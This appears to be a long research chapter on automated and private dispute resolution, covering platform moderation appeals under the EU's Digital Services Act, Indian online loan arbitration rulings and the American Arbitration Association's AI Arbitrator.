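A user can contest a decision only if the platform explains it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give reasons and tell users how to appeal, and it forbids them to decide appeals by software alone. The German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches in 2025, most of them about inadequate reasons for restrictions or reporting tools that were hard to use (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

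InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) summarises worse cases that The New York Times documented that year. Meta closed an English-learning page with almost a million followers, alleging fraud, and a JuneteenthNY project account with more than 500,000. It named no offending post in either case and rejected the appeals with no further review. A person may well have made those final decisions, as Meta promises. But automation bias does the most damage when a reviewer gets a flagged account and no specific post, because the reviewer then has little to go on except the software's conclusion.

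Even a quick correction may come too late. On 17 October 2026 Instagram disabled the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. The account was back within hours, but the organisers had needed it that day. *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026) reported that Meta apologised and said its AI had mistaken the account's unusual activity for a bot's. According to *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz* (Dobler, 2026), the company also blamed a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The two explanations are consistent if the organisers were using the tool to run their account.

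The organisers alleged censorship. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that other critics make the same charge because closures often hit queer and progressive accounts. Individual cases cannot show whether the charge is true, because nobody outside Meta knows how many similar accounts of other political leanings it closed. A mirrored-case test, which runs the same case twice and changes only the user's identity or politics, would provide much better evidence.

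Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed about 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Kieran Maynard added up the platforms' standardised reports and found a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39.1%. That rate excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes.

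The reversal rate differs from the error rate because users choose whether to appeal. In the middle row of the table, 41% of removals are wrong. If one in ten innocent users appeals but only one in fifty rule-breakers does, a perfect reviewer would reverse 78% of the appeals. A reviewer who approved whatever the software had done would reverse none. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals process was useless.

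Until now, people who appealed to Meta could not attach documents, for example to prove that a page was theirs. Meta's promises to change this became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and it has four months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The new appeal form will have space for a written explanation and will accept as many as three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, a group that has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) reports that she wants Meta to disclose who will examine the files and how much of that work will be automated. If a model reviews both the original post and the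 appeal, better evidence may help the user, but no second judge will have reviewed the case.

### The Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies

Meta set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to review some of its decisions, and funds it through a trust. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to comply unless that would break the law. The Board chooses a few dozen cases a year from hundreds of thousands of appeals, so it affects almost all other users only through its policy recommendations, which Meta may reject. On 4 June 2026 the Board criticised Meta's lack of transparency and consistency. It also found that Meta Verified, a paid service with round-the-clock support, gave users no effective way to recover a blocked account.

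The EU's dispute bodies take far more cases. Under Article 21 of the DSA, national regulators certify independent organisations to hear complaints against platforms. There are now eleven, all free to users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform pays whether it wins or loses.

Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust. The user fills in a short form, and staff check that the case is within the Centre's remit and ask the platform for the disputed content. People, not a model, then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. Decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026.

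Of the Centre's 10,285 decisions that year, 7,378 were defaults. Reviewers saw the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform in 59% of them. By then, users had asked the Centre to review more than 14,000 account suspensions. Over 5,000 of these were within its remit, but it had received enough material to decide fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those.

Appeals Centre Europe's latest figures are higher. The Centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that platforms got worse, because scams had become the largest group of eligible disputes, and the Centre overturns decisions about scams especially often.

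*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. That figure includes many defaults. Where User Rights did a full legal review, the rate was 72.1%. It had received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21.

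These rates come from disputes that users thought worth bringing, so they can't be generalized to the millions of decisions that nobody contests. But they show that a second reviewer often disagrees with a platform about the platform's own rules, even after the user has complained.

A favourable ruling may change nothing, because platforms are not bound by it. User Rights' recommended outcome prevailed in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and no change was needed. Users got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Some of the people reporting these figures work for User Rights, but its staff have no obvious reason to favour TikTok, since both platforms pay fees. One of them, Raphael Kneer, called TikTok surprisingly cooperative from the start, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's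 *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert*.

TikTok may comply less often when a ruling tells it to delete someone else's post. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 hate speech disputes to the Dublin centre over posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions but knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had carried out its ruling. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reported that the platforms had rejected or ignored the other rulings.

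Platforms also control the evidence. In 2025 YouTube said it was withholding user data because the Centre in Dublin lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *Social media platforms not cooperating on EU content disputes*. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, but Google, which owns YouTube, supplied only two of the more than 850 pieces of content that the Centre requested in the year to September 2026. A court that lacked a defendant's evidence could enter a default judgment and send bailiffs, whereas the dispute bodies can only send the user a ruling. Many users write back in frustration.

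The system's designers intended it to be stricter. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside review in a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019. Complainants paid a noticeable fee, which the platform refunded if they won, and the ruling bound the platform. Platforms made more accurate decisions under these rules. EU lawmakers then made the rulings non-binding, because they feared privatising the courts, and made the user's fee optional. Users choose which body hears their case, so any body that charges them loses cases to free rivals. The Dublin centre announced a five-euro fee but never charged it, and Hungary's regulator cut a fee of about ten euros to zero in March 2026.

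Sullivan and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. They work with an industry partnership whose members pay the bills, but the incentive they describe is real. In most private forums the danger is that the judge favours repeat players, whose many cases matter to the judge's income. Here the user picks the forum and the platform must pay, so a body could attract business by being generous to users. Users' low success rate in challenging account suspensions at the Dublin centre is some evidence that it doesn't do this. Charging users a fee would deter weak complaints, but it would also deter people with little money.

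Outside researchers hired by the European Commission concluded that the EU's out-of-court dispute system works but depends on better cooperation. Their *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problem areas, including the sharing of case information, fees and the implementation of rulings. A country with weak courts could easily copy the complaint forms and the reviewers, but it would also need a regulator that large platforms fear. Even in the EU, where fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, Meta mostly ignores the rulings.

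### Speed and scale

The platforms' best argument for automated judgment is that online harm happens faster than any tribunal can act. Thieves can use a fake login page to empty bank accounts in an afternoon, so a 65-day review would come too late. Meta handles billions of pieces of content, and no staff could read them all before they are published. Software also applies a written rule the same way at any hour, while tired reviewers in different offices may not.

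That argument is strong for first decisions but much weaker for appeals. The platforms in Maynard's tally decided 45.3 million EU complaints in six months. At that rate, spending five minutes on each complaint would take about 7.5 million hours a year, or roughly 4,200 full-time reviewers spread across the world's largest internet companies. Five minutes is a guess, and hard cases need longer, but large platforms could afford human appeals for closed accounts, which are a small part of the total.

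The case against letting a platform judge its own users holds even if its staff are honest, because the platform sets the threshold for acting based on its own losses, writes the policy that defines a mistake, and decides how much evidence outsiders see. More accurate models would reduce errors but leave these powers with the platform. A fair compromise would let software act immediately where delay is dangerous, and give users a prompt second decision from someone the platform does not control.

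### Where the platform's ruling is final

Outside Europe, few users have any recourse after an internal appeal. The first decision may also be less accurate for them, because software and reviewers handle some languages much better than others. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American research and advocacy group, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua in 2024 and 2025. It found too little training data and too few moderators who knew the language or dialect. Moderators in the Maghreb, for example, had to judge posts in Arabic dialects they did not understand. The research relied largely on surveys and interviews, so it explains how errors arise better than it shows how common they are.

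The problem also occurs in the EU. digiQ, a Slovak association, sent the Dublin centre posts that attacked Roma, migrants and other groups. Most were in Slovak and had either passed through the platforms' filters or never been assessed. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it could review, compared with 70% of all cases about hate speech that platforms had left online. digiQ chose which posts to send, which may explain some of the gap.

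Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. This could help Quechua speakers more than hiring any realistic number of moderators would. But coverage means only that the model can process the language. If the model uses the same threshold for both languages and flags 0.5% of innocent posts in English and 2% in Quechua, an innocent post in Quechua is four times as likely to be flagged. Users could check for such a gap only if Meta published error rates by language.

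For a driver or courier, a closed account means a lost job. A driver who earns 300 dollars a month more through an app than elsewhere, and could expect 49 more months of work, loses 14,700 dollars when the account is closed, perhaps over a suspected fake trip worth 10 dollars. The company can often replace the driver within days, so it loses very little from a mistake, and the formula above gives a low threshold.

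Drivers have won some protection in places with strong courts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers from Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found this review little more than symbolic and ruled that the drivers were entitled to an explanation. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring a human to decide on any suspension or dismissal, with written reasons and a right to a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

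A driver in a country without such a law, or without a court that would hear the case in time, can appeal only through the app's own form. Companies already have to build the European procedure, so they could voluntarily extend it to these drivers at little cost. But a driver who did not get the second review could not force the company to provide it.

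## Consent and appointment in online arbitration of small loans

A lender has little direct leverage over a borrower who stops paying, because the borrower already has the money. It cannot hold back funds as a marketplace can, or close an account as a delivery app can with a courier. The lender needs a ruling that banks and bailiffs will act on, and an arbitration award can be one. But an award binds only people who agreed to arbitrate, so whether the lender can enforce it depends largely on what the borrower agreed to.

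### Ways into a private forum

Consent is clearest after a dispute has begun, when both sides know what they are arguing about and choose a forum together. This rarely happens with debts, since the borrower has little reason to want a quick ruling. Companies of similar size often negotiate an arbitration clause before anything goes wrong, but consumers usually get theirs in standard terms that hardly anyone reads. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) cites a survey that found such clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of the Fortune 100 companies, and an estimate that arbitration clauses covered 60 million non-union workers. Sometimes one side asks a private body to open a case and proceeds whether or not the other side replies.

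Weak courts affect the two sides of a debt differently. A trader who is owed 200 dollars and could never afford to sue loses little by accepting a mediocre forum. The trader's consent is real, but it shows only that the forum is better than nothing. A slow court gives the debtor some protection, which a quick private forum removes.

Lenders can argue that quick arbitration also benefits borrowers by making loans cheaper or easier to get. Suppose 5% of 2,000-dollar loans go bad, and arbitration recovers 400 dollars more from each of these than the courts would. The lender gains an average of 20 dollars per loan, enough to cut the cost of borrowing by 1% of the sum lent or to accept some customers it would otherwise refuse. Whether it does so depends on competition. The argument also assumes that borrowers owed the extra 400 dollars, which is hard to know if the forum hears only from the lender.

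### From loan clause to frozen account

Indian banks and finance companies use online platforms such as Presolv360, AdresNow and Sama to pursue defaults without waiting for the country's crowded courts. One such case led to the Bombay High Court's *Ajazul Haque Khan Versus ICICI Bank Limited* (2026). Khan had a personal loan from ICICI, one of India's largest banks. He complained that the bank had persuaded him to replace older loans without explaining that the earlier lenders would charge him for leaving.

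Clause 28 of the loan terms allowed either side to appoint a platform from a list on ICICI's website to mediate. The list contained only one platform, and the appointment made by whichever side acted first bound the other. If mediation failed within 21 days, the same platform would run an online arbitration under its own rules, with a single arbitrator.

A lender starts an arbitration by sending the borrower a notice. Indian law then gives the two sides 30 days to agree on an arbitrator, and if they fail, either can ask the High Court to appoint one. A platform can appoint an arbitrator much faster by having software pick someone from its own panel.

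The arbitrator can issue interim orders without first hearing the borrower. In January 2026 Khan's arbitrator ordered him to disclose his assets and provide security within three days, and froze every bank account linked to his tax number. The order gave no dates except the loan agreement's, and the judge who later read it thought it came from a template. The order also stated that nobody had challenged the arbitrator's appointment and that the right to do so had therefore lapsed.

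If the borrower never appears, the arbitrator may decide on the lender's evidence alone, although Indian law does not treat absence as an admission. The arbitrator must put the award in writing and sign it. Once the period for challenging it ends, normally after three months, the lender can enforce it like a court judgment. A borrower can therefore lose savings by ignoring e-mails from an unfamiliar company.

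The best public figure on volume comes from Axis Bank, which told the Delhi High Court that arbitrators appointed by one side alone had made 76,000 awards in its disputes across India (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court shocked to find one arbitrator handled Axis Bank's 4,155 arbitrations*, 2026). Some or all of these disputes may have bypassed the online platforms. Figures on how many borrowers defend themselves are harder to find. In *Tata Capital Limited versus Dinesh Kapoor* (2025), the lender properly asked the Delhi High Court to appoint an arbitrator, and nobody appeared for the borrower. The same happened in another loan case before that court. Two cases do not give a rate, but they show that borrowers may fail to appear in a High Court as well as online.

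None of these steps requires a language model. A random draw takes a few lines of code, and a template needs only names and sums. *Presolv360 Convenes Judiciary, Government, Legal Experts And NITI Aayog* (LiveLaw, 2026) reports that Presolv360 launched an open-source AI library for finding precedents in August 2026. In the court cases described here, human arbitrators made the orders. But an arbitrator who fills in a template after hearing only one side may not contribute much more judgment than the software that chose them.

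### Radiance Galore v. Yes Bank

The leading case on platforms selecting arbitrators at random came before the Bombay High Court in July 2025. Yes Bank's loan agreement with a business called Radiance Galore let the bank appoint the arbitrator alone. After a dispute arose, the bank chose a platform, the platform's randomised algorithm selected an arbitrator, and the arbitrator ruled for the bank. Radiance Galore challenged the award. Thyagarajan's *After glitch, Bombay High Court quizzes ODR platforms* describes it as an interim award, while LexBlog's *Waste of an ODR process* says the arbitration had already finished.

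Yes Bank then withdrew the arbitration, although it had won. Justice Somasekhar Sundaresan quashed the award with both sides' consent and left them free to start again by a valid procedure. He held that under Indian law an arbitrator can be appointed only by agreement between the parties or by a court. He accepted that the platform was independent and the draw random, but this did not help the bank, because it alone had started the draw.

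The choice of platform matters even when software picks the arbitrator at random, which should be fairer than most human choices, because the draw is fair only among the people on the panel. Suppose arbitrators on one platform freeze accounts in 90% of cases and those on another do so in 50%. A lender that picks the first platform has raised its odds of a freeze from 50% to 90% before the software runs. The lender also has thousands of future cases to offer, so both platforms have a reason to keep it happy.

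The judge also gave Presolv360 and AdresNow, which had received appointment requests in many matters, four weeks to explain whether their software checks that a request rests on mutual consent or a court order. In particular, the judge asked whether it screens out requests under clauses that let one side choose the arbitrator.

Such a check would be easy to build. The platform could refuse to draw an arbitrator unless the lender uploaded a court order, a contract that named the platform, or the borrower's written agreement from after the dispute began. A language model could read the contracts and flag suspicious ones for staff. But a platform that turned away a bank's default cases might lose the bank to a less careful rival. Requiring every platform to run the check would remove that worry.

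### What counts as agreement

Lenders can still use platforms if the contract names the institution that will appoint the arbitrator. Krishnan (2025), in *Institutional Appointments After Radiance And Era*, contrasts the Yes Bank case with one in which the contract named the Mumbai Centre for International Arbitration. The Bombay High Court upheld the Centre's power to appoint, but ordered it to replace its chosen arbitrator because his or her law firm had worked for one party's corporate group.

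ICICI won a similar point in December 2025 against a borrower, Amit Chaurasia. According to IndiaLaw's *Pre-Agreed Online Dispute Resolution Clause Prevails*, the parties had agreed on the platform in advance, in terms the borrower could open from a web link in the loan approval letter. The court refused to replace the arbitrator but sent the two sides to its own mediation centre because the sums were modest.

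Nine days later, a lender lost in the Calcutta High Court in *Mahua Bhaumik And Anr vs Urgo Capital Limited* (2025). The owner of a transport firm and a co-borrower had taken a loan of 2,036,500 rupees, worth about 24,000 dollars when they signed. The firm carried textiles to Bangladesh. Unrest there hurt the business, and the borrowers missed instalments from April 2025. In October they asked the lender for help under a central bank scheme for struggling small firms. The lender recalled the loan two days later.

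On 11 November the lender proposed that Sama appoint an arbitrator, and gave the borrowers seven days to consent. On the seventh day they sent written objections to both the lender and Sama, but Sama appointed an arbitrator the next day. The loan agreement required an institution recognised by the government, and the judge found that the lender had departed from the agreement by going to a private platform.

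The lender argued that it had no influence over Sama's choice and that any objection should go first to the arbitrator. If the Calcutta High Court judge had agreed, the borrowers might have had to complete the whole arbitration before a court would hear their objection. Instead, the judge found that the defect was in the source of the arbitrator's authority and ended the arbitrator's mandate at once. With both sides' consent, the judge then appointed a Kolkata lawyer as arbitrator. The court said it had not examined Sama's internal procedures, so the ruling is not evidence that Sama's draw was biased.

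India's Supreme Court tightened the rule further in Bhadra International (2026). A notice from one side does not create consent, and a party who takes part in the arbitration can still object later unless they have waived that right in an express written agreement. A lender therefore cannot rely on a borrower's silence or participation in the online proceedings.

Khan's case, in May 2026, involved a cleverer clause. ICICI argued that Khan could have looked up its list of platforms when he signed and had therefore accepted the only one on it. Sundaresan, who also heard this case, rejected the argument because ICICI alone chose the platforms. The judge thought a longer list would not have helped, and the bank's new list of three names did not change the result.

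| Who picked the platform or arbitrator | How Indian courts have responded |
|---|---|
| The contract named an institution before any dispute | Upheld the choice, but replaced an arbitrator with a conflict of interest |
| The lender, from a list it had drawn up itself | Called the appointment unlawful |
| The lender, after the default | Ended the arbitrator's mandate or quashed the award |
| Both sides, in front of a judge | Appointed the platform or person they accepted |

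The first two rows differ less than they appear to. A borrower who never read the terms had no more say over a named platform than over an unnamed one, and the lender drafted the clause in both cases. Naming the platform in advance stops the lender from choosing a platform to suit itself after a default, and lets a careful borrower look the platform up, but it does little to reduce the platform's dependence on the lender.

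The judges are not opposed to online arbitration itself. After ICICI withdrew, both sides in Khan's case asked the court to choose a platform because the claim was fairly small, and Sundaresan appointed Presolv360.

### Why lenders carry on

The Indian rulings did not end the practice, and the Bombay High Court's *D S Textiles Versus IIFL Finance Limited* (2026) explains why. Three small firms had challenged arbitrations that a finance company had begun on its own, and the company's only response was to withdraw. Justice Sundaresan had seen this so often that he described it in the judgment as a strategy in which lenders give up the few cases that reach a judge and collect from the many borrowers who cannot afford to go to court.

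A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose control over the appointment earns the lender an extra g dollars in each case that the borrower does not take to court, and costs it L dollars in each case that the borrower does. If a share c of borrowers go to court, control pays as long as

(1 − c)g > cL

If controlling the arbitrator's appointment gains a lender 50 dollars from each borrower who does not go to court, and 1% of borrowers do, control is profitable unless each challenge costs the lender more than 4,950 dollars. If 10% went to court, that threshold would fall to 450 dollars. A lender that withdraws at the first hearing probably pays little more than a lawyer's fee for the morning. Courts could make control less profitable by ordering lenders to pay heavy costs, or by making challenges so simple that many more borrowers bring them.

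Sundaresan tried to publicize the judgment inside IIFL by ordering the company to put it before its board's audit committee. ICICI avoided the same order a week later by promising to review how it appoints arbitrators. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court told the Reserve Bank of India to caution all the banks it supervises. A regulator can act on thousands of cases at once, including those of borrowers who never complain.

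The Delhi case also shows how dependent an arbitrator can become on a repeat player such as a bank. Thyagarajan reports that one arbitrator had handled 4,155 of Axis Bank's cases in five years, which is about 830 a year, or more than three every working day. Someone working full time could give each case over two hours, so the workload alone does not prove carelessness. The greater worry is that an arbitrator who gets 830 fees a year through one bank can lose them all by ruling against it too often, whereas a borrower will probably never bring a second case. The judges held that this raises justifiable doubts about impartiality. A later section describes statistical tests of whether such arbitrators actually favour banks.

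Even a prompt objection may not stop an arbitrator from proceeding. In the Supreme Court of India case *Arth Micro Finance Private Ltd vs Shivalik Small Finance Bank Ltd* (2026), a small lender in dispute with a bank objected in writing that the arbitrator had close links with the bank. The arbitrator issued three interim orders anyway, and a High Court dismissed the appeal because it was late. Some older awards can also survive a challenge to a one-sided appointment. According to Sharma's *Bombay HC Upholds Pre-2015 Unilateral Arbitrator Appointments If Allowed Under Arbitration Clause*, a Bombay judge held in enforcement proceedings that one-sided appointments from before 23 October 2015 are not automatically invalid if the contract allowed them.

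### The Dutch e-Court

e-Court, a private arbitration service in the Netherlands, automated more of the work. During the 2010s it handled debt claims in bulk, many of them from health insurers whose customers had not paid their premiums. Software largely produced the rulings, while an arbitrator remained formally responsible. Consent came from the insurers' standard terms. Dutch law gave consumers a month to choose the ordinary courts instead, but the case stayed with e-Court if they did not respond.

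Early in 2018, journalists and debt advisers criticised e-Court as opaque and said that many debtors did not understand the choice they had. Dutch law requires a judge's permission before a bailiff can enforce an award. The courts had been granting this permission to e-Court's customers, but they paused while they sought guidance from the Supreme Court, and e-Court suspended its work.

The Netherlands has strong courts, but its permission rule is worth considering for countries with weak ones. Dutch judges could stop every e-Court award at the permission stage, whether or not the debtor had complained. In India, an award becomes enforceable once the time for a challenge has passed, so the courts mostly see arbitrators' appointments in cases that borrowers contest.

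Requiring permission would add work for courts that are already overloaded. If a judge spent ten minutes on each of Axis Bank's 76,000 awards, the checks would take about 12,700 hours, enough to occupy roughly seven judges for a year. Software could do the simplest checks, such as confirming that the contract names the platform, and leave doubtful cases to a judge. But a quick check of the paperwork would not reveal that a borrower never received the notice, which Shikha Ghosh, the borrower in the Delhi case, said had happened.

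### Forced arbitration by machine

Local law determines whether a company could remove the human arbitrator altogether. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes "by arbitration". Horton argues from the Act's text, structure and history that "arbitration" in 1925 meant a decision by a person. If so, federal law does not require courts to enforce clauses that send disputes to an AI system, and each state could decide whether to allow them. Horton prefers this to a nationwide ban or full federal protection because states could proceed step by step.

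Companies have good reasons to try AI arbitrators. A court that cannot explain its reasoning may violate due process, but arbitrators already rule in private and often without written reasons, so an opaque machine would change less in arbitration. Horton also thought that the prediction tools of 2024 worked best on simple debt claims and on disputes over whether a worker is an employee, which companies already often send to arbitration. Models have improved greatly since then, which strengthens this point.

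Lower cost is the third attraction. Since 2019 lawyers have filed "mass arbitrations", in which the company owes a fee on each of thousands of separate claims. If the fee were 2,000 dollars, 5,000 claims would cost the company 10 million dollars before anyone ruled on them. If an AI arbitrator reduced the fee to 5 dollars, they would cost 25,000 dollars. The company would lose much of its reason to settle early, but the claimants would be more likely to get a ruling.

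Supporters of arbitration have long argued that it widens access to justice. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1995 that arbitration's advantages could help individuals who have a complaint about a product and need something cheaper than a lawsuit. An AI arbitrator strengthens that argument, since it could make a 40-dollar claim worth bringing. But the benefit goes to whoever brings the claim. A customer who wants a refund gains a remedy, but in Indian loan disputes the claimant is usually the lender, so a cheaper ruling mainly speeds up collection.

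The repeat-player problem can persist with an AI arbitrator. The AI has no fees to lose by ruling against a bank, but its operator does, and the operator chooses the model and its instructions. An operator that depends on a bank's business could bias thousands of rulings by changing one prompt, whereas a lender using human arbitrators would need many of them to favor it.

Horton's reading has not settled the question, and the Supreme Court, which has repeatedly widened the Act since the 1980s, might reject it. Companies could also avoid it by paying a person to sign whatever the model drafts. A human issued the order that froze Khan's accounts, and a judge had to lift it.

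## How an AI arbitrator turns a case file into an award

In the Indian loan cases, software often picked the arbitrator, but a person issued the order. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run arbitrations since 1926, also uses software to draft the ruling. Its AI Arbitrator reads both sides' documents, analyses the issues and proposes an award, which a human arbitrator can rewrite before signing. The AAA opened the service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

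### From filing to signature

Suppose a roofer claims 18,000 dollars from a building contractor, who has withheld the last payment because the new roof leaks. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer files online with a short account of the dispute, the sum claimed and a copy of the arbitration clause. The roofer also pays 2,500 dollars to cover the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If the contractor refuses, the AAA refunds the 2,500 dollars, and the case moves to the AAA's ordinary procedure if the contract provides for it.

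In February 2026, the American Arbitration Association tightened its rule on when the timetable starts. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable started when the contractor responded or the deadline to respond passed, so a claimant might have treated silence as consent. It now starts only after the contractor has agreed. A contractor who agrees and then files nothing can still lose, because the case goes ahead.

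The roofer then has ten business days to submit arguments and evidence, the contractor has ten to answer, and the roofer has ten to reply. If the contractor has made a counterclaim, perhaps for water damage to the ceiling, the contractor gets ten more days to respond on that point. The original rules let the roofer make the final submission even on counterclaims. The software and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit, so they can't consider a photo of the leak that the contractor forgot to upload.

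The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries for mistakes. The software then summarises the whole case, including the positions, the key issues and a timeline, and both sides can comment on this summary for the arbitrator. If the software wrote that the roofer "accepts the roof leaked" when the roofer had said it leaked before the work began, the roofer could catch the error here. *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (Mayer Brown, 2025) explains that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator has not properly understood their case, and that this step is meant to help.

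The software also chooses the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The rules do not specify how, for instance whether it picks at random or looks for experience with roofs. The parties review a checklist of possible conflicts of interest, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*. They have far more say over who the arbitrator is than the Indian borrowers had. If either side objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA will remove the arbitrator, and the rules do not require it to find the objection justified first.

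The parties do not see the next steps. The software summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, such as whether the leak came from the roofer's work and whether the contract let the contractor withhold the whole payment. The arbitrator comments on the analyses, and the software drafts an award that gives brief reasons and sets out any damages, legal fees and division of costs. The arbitrator can approve the draft, edit it or write a new one. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

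| Stage | Who does the work | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, evidence and replies | The parties | Everything submitted |
| Summaries of each side's case | Software | The summaries, which they can correct |
| Summary of the dispute and timeline | Software | The summary, which they can comment on |
| Analysis of the key issues | Software, with the arbitrator's comments | Nothing |
| Draft award | Software | Nothing |
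| Final award | Human arbitrator | The signed award |

Once the award is final, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typing and arithmetic errors. For example, it can fix a mistake in adding up the roofer's invoices, but it can't reopen the question of who caused the leak, even if its answer was wrong. The parties can avoid this by agreeing at the start that the award will be advisory.

### The hidden draft

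The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* says that the platform "is not a black box" but also that parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award. There is a reasonable case for keeping them private. Human arbitrators don't share their notes or first drafts either, and if the parties saw the draft, the losing side could complain about any changes made in the final award.

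Unlike a human arbitrator's private draft, the AI's draft is not the arbitrator's own work, so comparing it with the award is the most direct way to find out how much the arbitrator contributed. That may matter in court. Two construction lawyers predicted in Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) that challenges to these awards would probably focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the human exercised independent judgment. A party would struggle to prove a lack of independent judgment, since the rules also bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know in each case whether the human had confirmed or overturned the software's decision. The AAA could at least publish how often arbitrators change the winner or the sum, without revealing anything about individual disputes.

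Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to have the software "make a preliminary decision in the case", but the AAA's web page calls it mainly a tool for analysis and summary that "does not make case decisions on its own". Which description fits better depends on how long the arbitrator spends with the file. At 500 dollars an hour, a plausible rate for a mid-range arbitrator, the roofer's 2,500 dollars would buy five hours even if the AAA kept none of it. The AAA also wants to handle ten times as many cases, according to *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, an interview published by McKinsey, which helped build the system. If all of that growth came from arbitrators working faster, they would spend one hour on a file that used to take ten. A later section covers how well people catch a model's errors under such pressure.

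Supporters reply that unaided arbitrators also miss things. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* recounts that Bridget McCormack, who was the AAA's president until October 2026 and before that chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had ignored key evidence. She repeatedly points out in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that people are unreliable. Letting the parties check the summaries is an improvement, because few arbitrators show the parties their understanding of the case before ruling, but it doesn't protect against bad reasoning from a correct summary.

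### Past awards as training material

The AAA developed the software with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, and built it on OpenAI's models. It trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, by Mayer Brown's account, and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The lawyers in Law360 put the number at about 1,400 cases. Several AI components work through the pleadings, issues, evidence and applicable law, according to the AAA's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*.

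The choice of cases matters as much as the model. In a dispute decided on paper, the past arbitrator had roughly the same material that the software gets. If witnesses testified, the award might have depended on something missing from the written file, such as a foreman's hesitation under questioning. Construction disputes decided on paper are also usually small and involve fairly standard contracts, so past awards are a better guide to new ones.

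Past awards can make rulings more predictable, since similar claims should get similar results, but they can't show which of the old rulings were wrong. The lawyers in Law360 also doubted that other collections of documents-only cases would be easy to find, which is a problem for arbitration centres in countries where private bodies keep few written awards. General-purpose models have improved so much that a new centre might not need a specially trained one, but it would still need decided cases to test the model on.

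A change to the software could also affect cases under way. The rules in force on the day of filing govern the whole case, but they don't guarantee that the software version will stay the same. By late 2026 the AAA's software had reached release 1.6. If an update made the model give less weight to handwritten invoices, a roofer who filed before the update could be judged by the new version without knowing it.

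### No awards by March

The service had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must consent to using it. Simson (2026) reported that month, in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, that many lawyers were also reluctant to be the first to try it. A case filed in February could not have been expected to finish by then, but one filed in the service's first two months could have, which suggests that very few people used it at the start.

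The party who owes money may have little reason to agree. If the contractor in the example earns or saves 10% a year on the withheld 18,000 dollars, each month of delay is worth only 150 dollars, and a cheaper process would also save the contractor legal fees. But people who expect to lose tend to prefer delay, and a firm short of cash may value it much more. Agreement is easier before a dispute, when neither side knows who will be the claimant. However, contracts signed after the launch may take years to produce many disputes, and Quinn Emanuel wonders whether some parties will instead write clauses that require a human decision-maker.

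In mid-May 2026, Quinn Emanuel still described the service as limited to construction disputes. The AAA has since expanded it to commercial disputes, still with two parties and documents only. The AAA's current web page lists five prizes and one nomination but not the number of cases filed or awards issued. The service may well have issued some awards by now, but there is no public count from which to judge its use.

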